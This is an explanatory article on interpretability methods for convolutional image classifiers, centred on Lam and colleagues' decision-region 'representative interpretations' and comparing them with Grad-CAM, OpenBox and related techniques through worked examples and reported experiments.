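# Finding the Common Decision Logic Behind an Image Classifier's Predictions on Many Similar Images

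## The problem: explaining a group of predictions without labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "dog". The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, whose layers scan a picture for local patterns. These networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). A different design, the transformer, has largely taken over since. Engineers train a network instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs match the labels on example pictures, and nobody can read a rule directly off the weights afterwards. Interpretability research tries to recover, in some usable form, what the network computes.

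Many explanations cover one image at a time. But a network may give the same label to thousands of similar images, and one explanation might apply to many of them. The *common decision logic* of such a group is whatever in the network's computation explains why they all get the same prediction. Finding it means identifying both the logic and the images it covers, often using only the trained network and unlabelled images.

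The practical concern is that a classifier may rely on a shortcut, also called a Clever Hans feature, which predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task. The name comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up on unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was there. Accuracy on test images often doesn't reveal the problem, because those images tend to carry the same markers. The hospital needs to know how many predictions rely on the marker, and which ones, and a single odd X-ray is not enough to show this.

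### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a block of numbers. In the example in Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, say 5 by 5 by 3. The layer slides each filter across the picture. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. This gives a grid of responses, which are high where the patch fits the filter's pattern. The filter uses the same 75 weights at every position, so an edge in the top left corner produces the same response as an identical edge in the bottom right.

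Twelve filters produce twelve grids of numbers. Stacked together, these grids form a *feature map*, in which each grid is called a channel. One can also read the map by position, as a list of numbers at each point, with one number from each filter. In an example from Li and colleagues, six filters turn a 32-by-32 picture into a 28-by-28 grid with six numbers at each point.

After a convolution, the network usually applies the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid, for example from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 in CS231n. The next convolutional layer takes the feature map as its input. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges and opposing colours, while those in deeper layers often respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

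The network ends in one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. The last layer outputs a class score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. Much of the work on explanation uses the scores from before this step.

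Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut the network in two at the last convolutional layer. Write $\psi(x)$ for the feature map that the convolutional part produces from an image $x$, and $G$ for the fully connected part. The vector of class scores is then

$$F(x) = G(\psi(x)).$$

The cut is convenient because the last convolutional layer combines fairly high-level features with a record of where in the image they occur. But an explanation of how $G$ uses the feature map leaves out how the convolutional layers produce it.

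### Heat maps and Grad-CAM

A *heat map*, or attribution map, shows how much each part of an image counted towards a prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, one of the most popular of the many methods for making heat maps. Lam and colleagues adapt it for their own method.

Take an image and a class $c$, say "dog", with score $y^c$ before softmax. Run the image through the network and keep the last convolutional feature map, writing $A^k_{ij}$ for the number at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $k$. For each of these numbers, compute the gradient: how fast the dog score would rise if that number rose slightly. Then average the gradients over the $Z$ positions of each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

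$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together cell by cell, and replace negative results with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative cells because they want only the evidence in favour of the class. Negative cells probably belong to other things in the picture, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted those things too. For the VGG and AlexNet networks, the map is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The procedure requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining or change to the network.

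To see how this works and where it can go wrong, suppose the feature map has only two channels on a 2-by-2 grid.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, value | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, value | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Heat map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

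The weights are the average gradients, 0.5 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2. The finished heat map marks the top left and bottom right cells equally strongly. But multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give the bottom right cell a score of zero, because channel 1's gradient and channel 2's activation are both zero there. The heat map marks that cell because averaging spread channel 1's importance over the whole grid.

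The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-type network on ImageNet with all the weights from the lower part of its last feature map fixed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still placed the right label among its top five 87.0% of the time. Yet Grad-CAM marked areas within those rows as important.

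*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault to the averaging step, which treats a channel as equally important everywhere in the feature map. That assumption is defensible when the object fills the frame, but much less so for a small tumour in a brain scan. The paper proves that the averaged weights never approximate the gradients better than weights fitted to the gradients' dominant spatial pattern, and usually do worse. HiResCAM, an older alternative, multiplies gradient and value cell by cell without averaging. In the toy example, it gives 8 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. Heat maps are evidence about what a network relied on, but their accuracy depends on how they are computed, and any errors carry over into a method that sorts images by their heat maps.

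### One prediction, a group, or the whole model

An explanation of a single prediction, such as a Grad-CAM heat map, is called a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, as Network Dissection does by matching a network's internal units to visual concepts that people can name. Explanations of groups fall between the two, and the terms for them are less settled. *ReasonX* (2026) defines the target of a group explanation as a sub-population of similar instances that have the same prediction and similar explanations. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses "semi-local" for explanations of images that belong to one category or share a semantic concept. A group can fit the second definition without fitting the first, because a category such as "ship" is a human grouping that exists before anyone examines the network,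 and its images need not share an explanation.

Some models don't have this problem. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers that distinguish species of iris. The linear classifier relies on sepal width for every flower, so explaining one of its predictions explains them all. The nonlinear classifier uses different combinations of sepal width and length for different flowers.

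Deep networks are nonlinear, so they can rely on different features for different images of the same class. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the wheelhouse was a good indicator of the class for some ships, while the sails or the bow mattered more for others, and the heat maps differed accordingly. A single heat map that highlights the sails does not show that the network labels other ships by their wheelhouses, or how many of those there are. Averaging all the heat maps obscures the sails, wheelhouse and bow. The average is strongest at the centre of the image, which probably has more to do with where photographers put ships than with how the network recognises them.

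A useful answer would separate the sails, the wheelhouse and the bow, and match each to a set of images. A person could in principle do this by going through the heat maps one at a time, but Lapuschkin and colleagues call that laborious and costly, and they looked for shortcuts in a collection of 9,963 images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that most studies that use heat maps to find shortcuts still examine images one by one and run no statistical test across the dataset.

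*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (2020) points out that local explanations combined by computer may not be consistent with one another. The explanation of how group B differs from group A should be the reverse of the explanation of how A differs from B, and the differences from A to B and from B to C should add up to the difference from A to C. Explanations computed separately for each image and then pooled are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

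### What the task asks for

The inputs are a trained classifier $F$ and a set $R$ of unlabelled *reference images*, which a method searches for a group. Lam and colleagues' version also takes one input image whose prediction is to be explained. The output is a subset of $R$ and a description of what $F$'s predictions on that subset have in common. The *coverage* of an explanation is the number or share of images to which it applies.

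"Unlabelled" here means without human labels. A method may use the network's predicted class for every reference image, along with the feature maps and gradients. It may not use concept annotations, which record which images contain sails, stripes or a hospital's marker, for example. Lam and colleagues regard such annotation as too expensive for most real applications. Even with enough money, nobody can annotate a shortcut they haven't thought of.

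The method must also be *post hoc*, meaning it works on the trained network without changing or retraining it. Researchers have designed networks with explanations built in, but a hospital that already runs a classifier wants to understand that classifier, and a rebuilt one might use different logic to assign the same labels.

These restrictions create a circular problem. The group consists of the images that the network handles by the same logic, so the researcher must know the logic to decide which images belong. But finding that logic requires the group, because the logic is what many predictions have in common. A single image is not enough, because one prediction does not show which parts of the computation would recur in others and which are specific to that image. Lam and colleagues consider this a more serious difficulty than the narrow reach of existing methods.

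One approach is to fix the group by an outside criterion and then look for the logic. Taking every image with the predicted label "ship" gives the centre of the picture as the explanation again. Taking the images most similar to a chosen one makes the explanation depend on the measure of similarity, which may have little to do with what drives the prediction. The other approach is to search for the group and the logic together, as Lam and colleagues do with a region of feature space and the images inside it. Ordinary clustering algorithms handle a similar circular problem by guessing the groups, computing a centre for each, reassigning the points and repeating until little changes.

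A joint search needs a further rule, however, because it has trivial solutions. A group can be a single image, which shares its logic with itself. At the other extreme, a group can be all the images predicted as "ship", which share only the fact that the ship score was highest. Neither solution is useful. The designer of a method therefore has to decide how much detail to give up to cover more images, and a different choice may well group the same images differently.

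Looking alike, getting the same prediction, and getting it for the same reason are three different kinds of similarity between images. The network may label one photograph of a sailing boat by its sails and a very similar one by its bow. It can give a yacht and a container ship the same label for different reasons, even though they look different. It may also label two X-rays of very different lungs "pneumonia" because both carry the same hospital's marker. Lam and colleagues object to methods that explain a prediction by displaying similar images, because nothing guarantees that the network applied the same logic to those images. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a classifier can also reach the same prediction in different ways.

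Researchers disagree about what counts as "the same reason" inside a network and have offered four answers. The images in a group may share a decision region in feature space, a pattern in their heat maps, a set of concepts extracted from the network's internal representation, or a pattern in how the network uses its internal units.

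## The shared thing is a decision region

Lam and colleagues propose that the images in a group share a region of feature space. A network's decision boundary, where its two highest class scores are equal, is made of flat pieces. A few of these pieces can bound a region in which the network gives a single prediction, and the images whose feature maps lie inside it form the group. Because the pieces come from the network, nobody has to guess in advance what the images have in common. The method builds on OpenBox, which Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*.

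### OpenBox: exact weights inside a polytope

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, and a chain of such steps reduces to one weighted sum per class. The network is nonlinear only because different inputs switch on different units.

A very small network shows this. It has two input numbers, $a$ and $b$, and two classes, "ship" and "other". The ship score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-1)$, and the score for "other" is always 1. Two units give four on-off patterns:

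| First unit | Second unit | Ship score minus other score | Scores are equal where |
|---|---|---|---|
| off ($a \le 1$) | off ($b \le 1$) | $-1$ | never |
| on ($a > 1$) | off ($b \le 1$) | $a - 2$ | $a = 2$ |
| off ($a \le 1$) | on ($b > 1$) | $b - 2$ | $b = 2$ |
| on ($a > 1$) | on ($b > 1$) | $a + b - 3$ | $a + b = 3$ |

Each row is a linear classifier that applies in one part of the plane. Only $a$ matters in the second row, and only $b$ matters in the third.

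Chu and colleagues prove the same for any network whose activation functions are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of straight segments, as the ReLU does. They call the list of all the units' states the configuration. Write $z^{(l)}$ for the inputs to the units of layer $l$. Once the configuration is fixed, each unit's output is a known slope times its input plus a known constant, so

$$z^{(l+1)} = \tilde{W}^{(l)} z^{(l)} + \tilde{b}^{(l)},$$

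where both coefficients depend only on the configuration. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{W}x + \hat{b}).$$

Every $z$ is therefore a linear function of the input, and "this unit is on" is a linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities of one configuration form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. All inputs in the polytope share one linear classifier, and the rows of $\hat{W}$ give the exact weight of every input feature for every class. OpenBox runs the training images through the network, records each new configuration and computes its linear classifier.

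This method is appealing because it involves no approximation. LIME, a popular alternative, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. When Chu and colleagues compared LIME with OpenBox on 600 test images of coats and pullovers, LIME's predictions often differed greatly from the network's, while OpenBox's matched on every image. Setting each image's most heavily weighted features to zero also changed the network's predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox. Researchers in formal verification, which tries to prove what a network can and cannot output, use the same division into polytopes. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) derives explanations from it.

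OpenBox suggests a very strict definition of common decision logic for a group of images, where two images share that logic if the network applies exactly the same weights to both.

### Why exact polytopes cover so few images

In networks of realistic size, hardly any two images meet that definition. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, counted how many linear regions the images of a dataset occupy. Their redundancy ratio is $(n-m)/n$ for $n$ images in $m$ regions, so it is zero when every image has its own region. The ratio was almost zero for VGG-19 and three residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An explanation that holds for only one region would therefore usually cover a single photograph.

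Even very small networks treat similar images differently. Chu and colleagues trained a network with only ten hidden units to tell ankle boots from bags, and its 8,000 training images fell into 78 polytopes. The weights that applied to a test image were identical to those for its nearest neighbour in only about half of cases, both for this pair of classes and for coats and pullovers.

A network can have far more regions than there are images even if it has far fewer than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the expected number of regions in a newly initialised network is far below this maximum, and argues that this roughly continues to hold during training. Training also seems to divide the space most finely around the data. When He and colleagues fed random noise to small networks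 trained on handwritten digits, they got a redundancy ratio above 0.8, so most of the noise images shared regions, while the real digits did not.

Working at a later layer helps somewhat. In a network with five hidden layers, He and colleagues found that the first layer's on-off pattern alone was different for almost every image, while more images shared patterns in later layers. This is another reason for Lam and colleagues to cut the network at the last convolutional layer, so that only the units in the fully connected part $G$ divide up the space.

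A large polytope can contain images that the network labels differently. Chu and colleagues also trained networks whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero, which makes them easier to interpret. In one of these networks, a single polytope held 3,932 of the 4,000 coats and 3,942 of the 4,000 pullovers in the training data. The same linear classifier applied to all the images in that polytope, and it distinguished coats from pullovers with 89.4% accuracy. An exact polytope can therefore be too narrow for a group of predictions in one network and too broad in another.

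### Keeping only the borders between classes

Lam and colleagues solve this by ignoring most of the borders between polytopes. When an image crosses from one polytope to another, the weights change, but the prediction usually doesn't. The prediction changes only at the surface where the two highest class scores are equal. They extend each flat piece of this surface to a full hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions, and call it a linear boundary. The set of all linear boundaries of $G$ is written $\mathcal{P}$. In the small network, with $a$ and $b$ now standing for the feature map, $\mathcal{P}$ contains the lines $a=2$, $b=2$ and $a+b=3$, but not the lines $a=1$ and $b=1$, where units switch on.

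For an input image $x$, the method chooses a subset $P(x)$ of these boundaries. Lam and colleagues define the decision region as the set of all feature maps that lie on the same side of every chosen boundary as $\psi(x)$, and say that it covers the images whose feature maps lie inside it. The region is the whole space when no boundaries are chosen, and each added boundary either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged.

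A decision region in this sense is usually smaller than the full set of inputs with one label. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, shows that this full set is a union of polyhedra and may be disconnected. In the small network, the feature maps labelled "ship" form an L-shaped area that no single convex region can fill. So a class may need several regions, which is useful if the class contains several groups.

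The rule for choosing boundaries has two parts. Let $R$ be the reference images and $D(x)$ those among them that the network assigns to a different class from $x$. The method looks for

$$\max_{P(x)\subseteq\mathcal{P}} |P(x)\cap R| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P(x)\cap D(x)| = 0,$$

where $P(x)\cap R$ means the reference images that the region covers. In words, the region should cover as many reference images as possible and none that the network labels differently. Lam and colleagues call the number of covered reference images the region's representativeness, and the region itself is the representative interpretation of $x$.

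This is how they avoid the circular problem in which the group and the logic depend on each other. They describe it as co-clustering because one search produces both a cluster of images and a cluster of boundaries.

### Sampling boundaries from images

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, because the number of linear boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) note this growth in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, which adapts the method to networks that classify graphs such as molecules. Lam and colleagues therefore use a sample $\mathcal{Q}$ of the boundaries, taking one from each of a set of reference images.

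OpenBox supplies the formula. For a feature map $t$, let $\Delta G(t)$ be the highest class score minus the second highest. Around the feature map of a given image, this difference is a linear function, so its gradient gives the coefficients and subtraction gives the offset:

$$W = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Delta G(t)}{\partial t}\right|_{t=\psi(x)}, \qquad \beta = \Delta G(\psi(x)) - \langle W, \psi(x)\rangle.$$

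Here $\langle W, \psi(x)\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $W$ and $\psi(x)$. The boundary is the set of feature maps $t$ with $\langle W,t\rangle+\beta=0$. In the small network, the image at $(4,0)$ has a ship score of 3 and an other score of 1, so $\Delta G = 2$. Raising $a$ increases $\Delta G$ at a rate of 1 and changing $b$ has no effect, so $W=(1,0)$ and $\beta = 2-4=-2$. The boundary is therefore $a=2$, as in the table. Computing $W$ and $\beta$ takes one forward pass and one backward pass through $G$.

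The formula can misplace a boundary or give none, so Lam and colleagues' claim that it gives exactly one of the network's linear boundaries for any image is slightly too strong. The formula extends the weights at the image to the point where the scores would be equal, but the network may switch to other weights before that point. Suppose the only feature is $a$, and one class scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3)$ while the other always scores 1. For an image at $a=4$, the score difference is $2a-5$, so the formula puts the boundary at $a=2.5$. But the second unit is off there, so the scores are 1.5 and 1, and the real boundary is at $a=2$. Chu and colleagues' plots show polytopes that the decision boundary does not pass through, and images in these polytopes can produce misplaced boundaries in the same way. The formula gives no boundary at $(0,0)$ in the small network, because the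 gradient there is zero.

The search still works despite this, because the method checks each region against the network's actual predictions for the reference images. But it means some sides of a region may not be part of the network's own decision boundary.

Sampling causes another difficulty. With boundaries missing, there may be no way to separate $x$ from every image that the network labels differently. Lam and colleagues therefore allow some slack, $\delta$:

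$$\max_{P(x)\subseteq\mathcal{Q}} |P(x)\cap R| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P(x)\cap D(x)| \le \delta.$$

Using every boundary in $\mathcal{Q}$ gives the smallest possible region around $x$, and the slack $\delta$ is the number of differently labelled images still inside it. So $\delta$ is not tuned, and it is as small as the sample permits. If the sample for the small network contained only $b=2$, an image at $(0,0)$ would always be on the same side as $(4,0)$, and the method would have to allow it inside the region.

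### A covering problem and a greedy solution

The search is now finite but still large, since fifty sampled boundaries have about $10^{15}$ subsets. Each boundary cuts off some set of images. The task is to choose boundaries that together cut off all but $\delta$ of the differently labelled images, while cutting off as few images as possible overall. Lam and colleagues show that this task belongs to a known problem type, submodular cost submodular cover.

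"Submodular" means that returns diminish. Because two boundaries may cut off some of the same images, adding a boundary to a collection removes no more additional images than adding it to a subset of that collection. This holds for both the number of images lost, which is to be minimized, and the number of differently labelled images removed, which is what the chosen boundaries must cover.

Problems in this family are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The family includes the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Choosing boundaries is harder in one respect, because their penalties overlap too.

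Lam and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It begins with no boundaries, so that the region covers everything. In each round it computes the following ratio for every unused boundary $h$ and adds the one with the lowest value:

$$\frac{|P(x)\cap R| - |(P(x)\cup\{h\})\cap R|}{|P(x)\cap D(x)| - |(P(x)\cup\{h\})\cap D(x)|}.$$

The numerator counts all the images that $h$ would remove, and the denominator counts the unwanted ones among them, which are those with a different label. A low ratio means that the boundary removes few wanted images for each unwanted one. The algorithm stops when at most $\delta$ unwanted images remain, which takes at most as many rounds as there are boundaries. It never drops a boundary it has chosen, so it can miss the best combination.

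The lowest possible ratio is 1, for a boundary that removes only unwanted images, so a boundary that removes one unwanted image and nothing else ties with one that removes a thousand. Bajaj and colleagues count only wanted items in the numerator and add a small constant to it. Without the constant, their ratio is Lam and colleagues' ratio minus 1, so the order stays almost the same, but the constant breaks ties in favour of the boundary that removes more. They also add an outer loop that finds one region for a class, sets aside everything it covers and searches again among the rest, until regions cover the whole class. This divides the class into groups without anyone having to pick an input image.

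### A worked run

Suppose there are seven reference images. The small network labels four of them "ship", with feature maps $(4,0)$, $(5,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,5)$. It labels the remaining three "other", with feature maps $(1.2, 1.3)$, $(1.4, 1.1)$ and $(0,0)$. The two near the middle each have a ship score of 0.5, below the constant 1.

Sampling from $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(1.2,1.3)$ gives the boundaries $a=2$, $b=2$ and $a+b=3$. The input image is $(4,0)$. None of the "other" images is on the input image's side of all three boundaries, so $\delta=0$. At the start, the region covers all seven images, including three unwanted ones.

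| Boundary | Side with the input | Images removed | Unwanted images among them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=2$ | $a>2$ | 5 | 3 | 5/3 |
| $b=2$ | $b<2$ | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| $a+b=3$ | $a+b>3$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The line $a=2$ removes all three unwanted images, but also the ships at $(0,4)$ and $(0,5)$. The line $b=2$ removes only those two ships. The line $a+b=3$ removes only the three unwanted images, so the algorithm chooses it. The search ends after one round because no unwanted images remain, and all four ships are covered.

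The result also shows diminishing returns. Adding $a=2$ at the start would have removed five images, but adding it after $a+b=3$ would remove only two, because $a+b=3$ has already removed the three "other" images.

OpenBox would have put the four ships in two polytopes, one with weights $(1,0)$ and the other with weights $(0,1)$. The decision region contains all four, but this leaves open whether they are classified for the same reason. The region doesn't cover the whole class. An image at $(2.5, 0)$ would be classified as a ship with a score of 1.5, but it lies outside the region because $2.5+0$ is less than 3.

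### Turning the region into heat maps and a ranking

A list of hyperplanes in feature space means nothing to a person, so Lam and colleagues draw each boundary as a heat map. They adapt Grad-CAM, with the coefficients $W$ in place of the gradients of a class score. First they flip the signs of $W$ and $\beta$ if necessary, so that the input image is on the positive side. Then they average $W$ over the positions in each channel to get a channel weight:

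$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j W^k_{ij}.$$

The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM, and the heat map for the region is the average of the maps for its boundaries.

This differs from ordinary Grad-CAM in two ways. First, it uses the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival, so the map shows what separates them. Second, all images covered by the region share one set of channel weights because they lie on the same side of the same boundaries. Only the feature map changes from image to image. If the weights are large for channels that respond to beards, the map should mark the beard in each photograph, wherever it is.

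The formula uses the same averaging step that causes problems in Grad-CAM, so these heat maps can also mark places that don't help keep an image inside the region.

Lam and colleagues also rank the covered images by how similar they are to the input, using what they call semantic distance:

$$Dist(x,x') = \sum_{h\in P(x)} \left|\langle W_h,\psi(x)\rangle - \langle W_h,\psi(x')\rangle\right|.$$

Each term compares the positions of two images along the direction perpendicular to one boundary. Differences parallel to all the chosen boundaries are ignored because they don't bring an image closer to leaving the region. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance counts every difference between two feature maps, including many that don't affect the prediction.

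With very few boundaries, the method can rank a dissimilar image above a similar one. In the worked run, the only boundary has $W=(1,1)$, so an image's position is $a+b$. The distance from $(4,0)$ to $(0,4)$ is 0, and the distance from $(4,0)$ to $(5,0)$ is 1. The method would therefore rank $(0,4)$, which has none of feature $a$, as a perfect match for $(4,0)$, ahead of the near-copy $(5,0)$.

### Do the heat maps carry over to new images?

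Lam and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: cats and dogs, faces labelled male or female, retinal scans in four classes (one healthy and three diseased), and food and non-food photographs. For each dataset, they trained a VGG-19, a standard convolutional network with ReLU units, starting from weights learned on ImageNet. They used 2,500 training images per class as reference images, except for the small food dataset, where they used all 3,000 training images. They sampled 50 boundaries.

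They tested whether an explanation made from one image still works on others. They clustered the reference images in feature space and built an explanation from the image nearest each cluster centre. This gave 20 explanations for each two-class dataset and 40 for the retinal scans. They then applied the explanations to 1,000 test images that they hadn't used to make them. Each test image got the explanation for the region it fell in or, if it fell in none, the explanation for the nearest cluster centre.

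To score a heat map, they kept the 20% of pixels that it marked as most important, blacked out the rest and ran the network again. Let $Y(e)$ be the score of the class in question for image $e$, and $Y(e')$ its score for the masked copy. Average Drop is the mean, over all the images, of

$$\frac{\max(0,\; Y(e)-Y(e'))}{Y(e)},$$

and lower is better. A fall from 0.90 to 0.72 counts as a drop of 20%, and a rise counts as zero. Average Increase is the percentage of images whose score rises after masking, and higher is better. It rewards maps that remove distracting parts of the picture.

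The comparison methods were Grad-CAM, two later variants called Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and ACE, which extracts concepts by clustering pieces of images. None of them includes a rule for reusing an explanation on other images, so Lam and colleagues supplied one. For the three heat-map methods, they took the channel weights from the image nearest each cluster centre and applied them to every test image that was closer to that centre than to any other. The figures are means over five runs, with Average Drop first and Average Increase second.

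| Dataset | Lam and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2.00 / 30.72 | 2.30 / 32.90 | 3.07 / 29.12 | 3.72 / 28.10 | 36.27 / 1.36 |
| Gender | 12.70 / 6.12 | 23.01 / 4.40 | 29.53 / 3.46 | 23.88 / 3.30 | 46.37 / 2.26 |
| Retinal scans | 12.57 / 27.54 | 35.34 / 22.02 | 21.04 / 23.24 | 14.12 / 25.60 | 65.36 / 4.44 |
| Food | 8.08 / 26.66 | 9.22 / 23.34 | 9.04 / 22.14 | 10.44 / 19.56 | 39.88 / 24.80 |

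The representative interpretations had the lowest Average Drop on all four datasets and the highest Average Increase on three. Their advantage was clearest on the gender data, where the drop was 12.70%, compared with 23.01% for Grad-CAM. On cats and dogs, the drops were close, at 2.00% and 2.30%, and Grad-CAM had a higher Average Increase. On the retinal scans, the method did far better than Grad-CAM but only slightly better than Score-CAM, whose drop had a standard deviation of 1.39 points across runs.

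These results are good evidence that the region's channel weights transfer better than weights taken from a single image, but weaker evidence that its heat maps are better. The table doesn't include Grad-CAM maps made with weights computed afresh for each new image. Anyone using Grad-CAM would make the maps this way, since it takes little computation. ACE was also at a disadvantage because it works with whole pieces of an image and can't keep exactly 20% of the pixels.

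A second experiment used 1,000 reference images as inputs and applied each explanation to varying numbers of the input's most similar reference images. When the only image was the input itself, Score-CAM had a slightly lower drop on three of the four datasets, as expected, since it is designed to find the map that best preserves a single image's score. When other images were included, the representative interpretations had the lowest drop on all four datasets. But the methods were scored on different neighbours, which Lam and colleagues chose by semantic distance for their own method and by Euclidean distance for the others. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better neighbours rather than better maps.

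### How much the regions cover, and how well they match the network

In the paper's supplement, Lam and colleagues test the regions directly, without heat maps, by turning each set of 20 or 40 regions into a crude classifier. An image inside a region gets the label of the image that the region was built from. If several regions cover an image, the label comes from the region with the most reference images. Coverage is the percentage of images inside at least one region. Agreement is the percentage of covered images for which this label matches the network's prediction.

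| Dataset | Coverage, reference images | Coverage, unseen images | Agreement, reference images | Agreement, unseen images | Network's own accuracy, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.83% | 99.84% | 99.85% | 99.28% | 98.80% |
| Gender | 97.95% | 98.18% | 99.63% | 98.98% | 94.00% |
| Retinal scans | 99.69% | 99.88% | 98.98% | 98.44% | 97.50% |
| Food | 99.45% | 99.68% | 99.84% | 98.54% | 98.50% |

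On the gender data, 20 regions together cover about 4,900 of the 5,000 reference images, so the average region must contain at least 245 images, while an exact polytope in a network of this kind would typically contain one. The coverage figures pool all the regions, so they don't give the size of any single region.

Agreement of 98% or 99% doesn't prove that the regions capture what the network does, because these tasks are easy. A person who knew nothing about the network but labelled every photograph correctly would agree with it as often as the network is right, which is 98.50% of the time on the food data (last column of the table). The regions' agreement is almost the same, at 98.54%.

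The gender data are the best evidence in the paper that the regions follow the network and not just the classes. The network mislabels 6% of the unseen faces, yet the regions disagree with it on only about 1% of the faces they cover. The regions must therefore be repeating its mistakes, which they could not do by following the correct labels alone. They would repeat more than half of those mistakes even if every uncovered face and every disagreement were a network error.

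Lam and colleagues also varied the number of sampled boundaries from 1 to 70. Agreement was poor with very few, because a handful of hyperplanes can't approximate a complicated decision boundary. Agreement levelled off by about 50, so they used 50 throughout.

### Women's eyes and people who are not food

In the first of two case studies, the input is a photograph of a woman that the network labels "female". The four most similar images by semantic distance all show adult women, while the fourth most similar by Euclidean distance shows a baby. The representative interpretation highlights the eyes and eyebrows in all five pictures, while the maps from the other methods highlight different parts of the face in different pictures. Score-CAM's mask preserves the "female" score best on the input image, but the representative interpretation does best on all four similar images.

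In the second case, from the food data, the input photograph shows a person in front of natural scenery, and the network labels it "non-food". The similar images chosen by semantic distance all contain people, and the region's heat maps mark the people's bodies. The nearest images by Euclidean distance contain large areas of scenery. Grad-CAM and its two variants mark the person in the input but the scenery in those neighbours. ACE, which scored badly in the main experiment, marks scenery fairly consistently in both the input and the neighbours.

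Lam and colleagues conclude that the common logic of the first group is "contains a human body", and that the other methods fail because their maps are inconsistent. The region gives a more coherent picture, but the example also shows that the explanation depends heavily on the choice of group. The same photograph could plausibly belong to a group of photographs of people or a group of landscapes, and the network might use both the person and the scenery to reject it as food. The method returns only one region, so it favours whichever group that region's boundaries pick out.

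### The cost of making regions as large as possible

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses automated logical reasoning to find regions of input space for which the explanation is provably correct, whereas Lam and colleagues only check theirs against a sample of images. Such a proof would remove the need for slack.

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, also use the on-off patterns of OpenBox. They start with an image and the few others whose patterns are most similar, then keep only about 9 to 15 units whose states distinguish these images from the rest. All images that share those states form a "relaxed decision region", which is much larger than an exact polytope but can contain more than one predicted class.

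They compared the two kinds of region on photographs of pets, using three networks trained only to tell cats from dogs. They tested whether a region built around one animal would collect others of the same breed. The share of same-breed images was 35% to 41% for their own regions and 4.5% to 5.6% for Lam and colleagues'. Taking the nearest images by Euclidean distance gave 17% to 28%.

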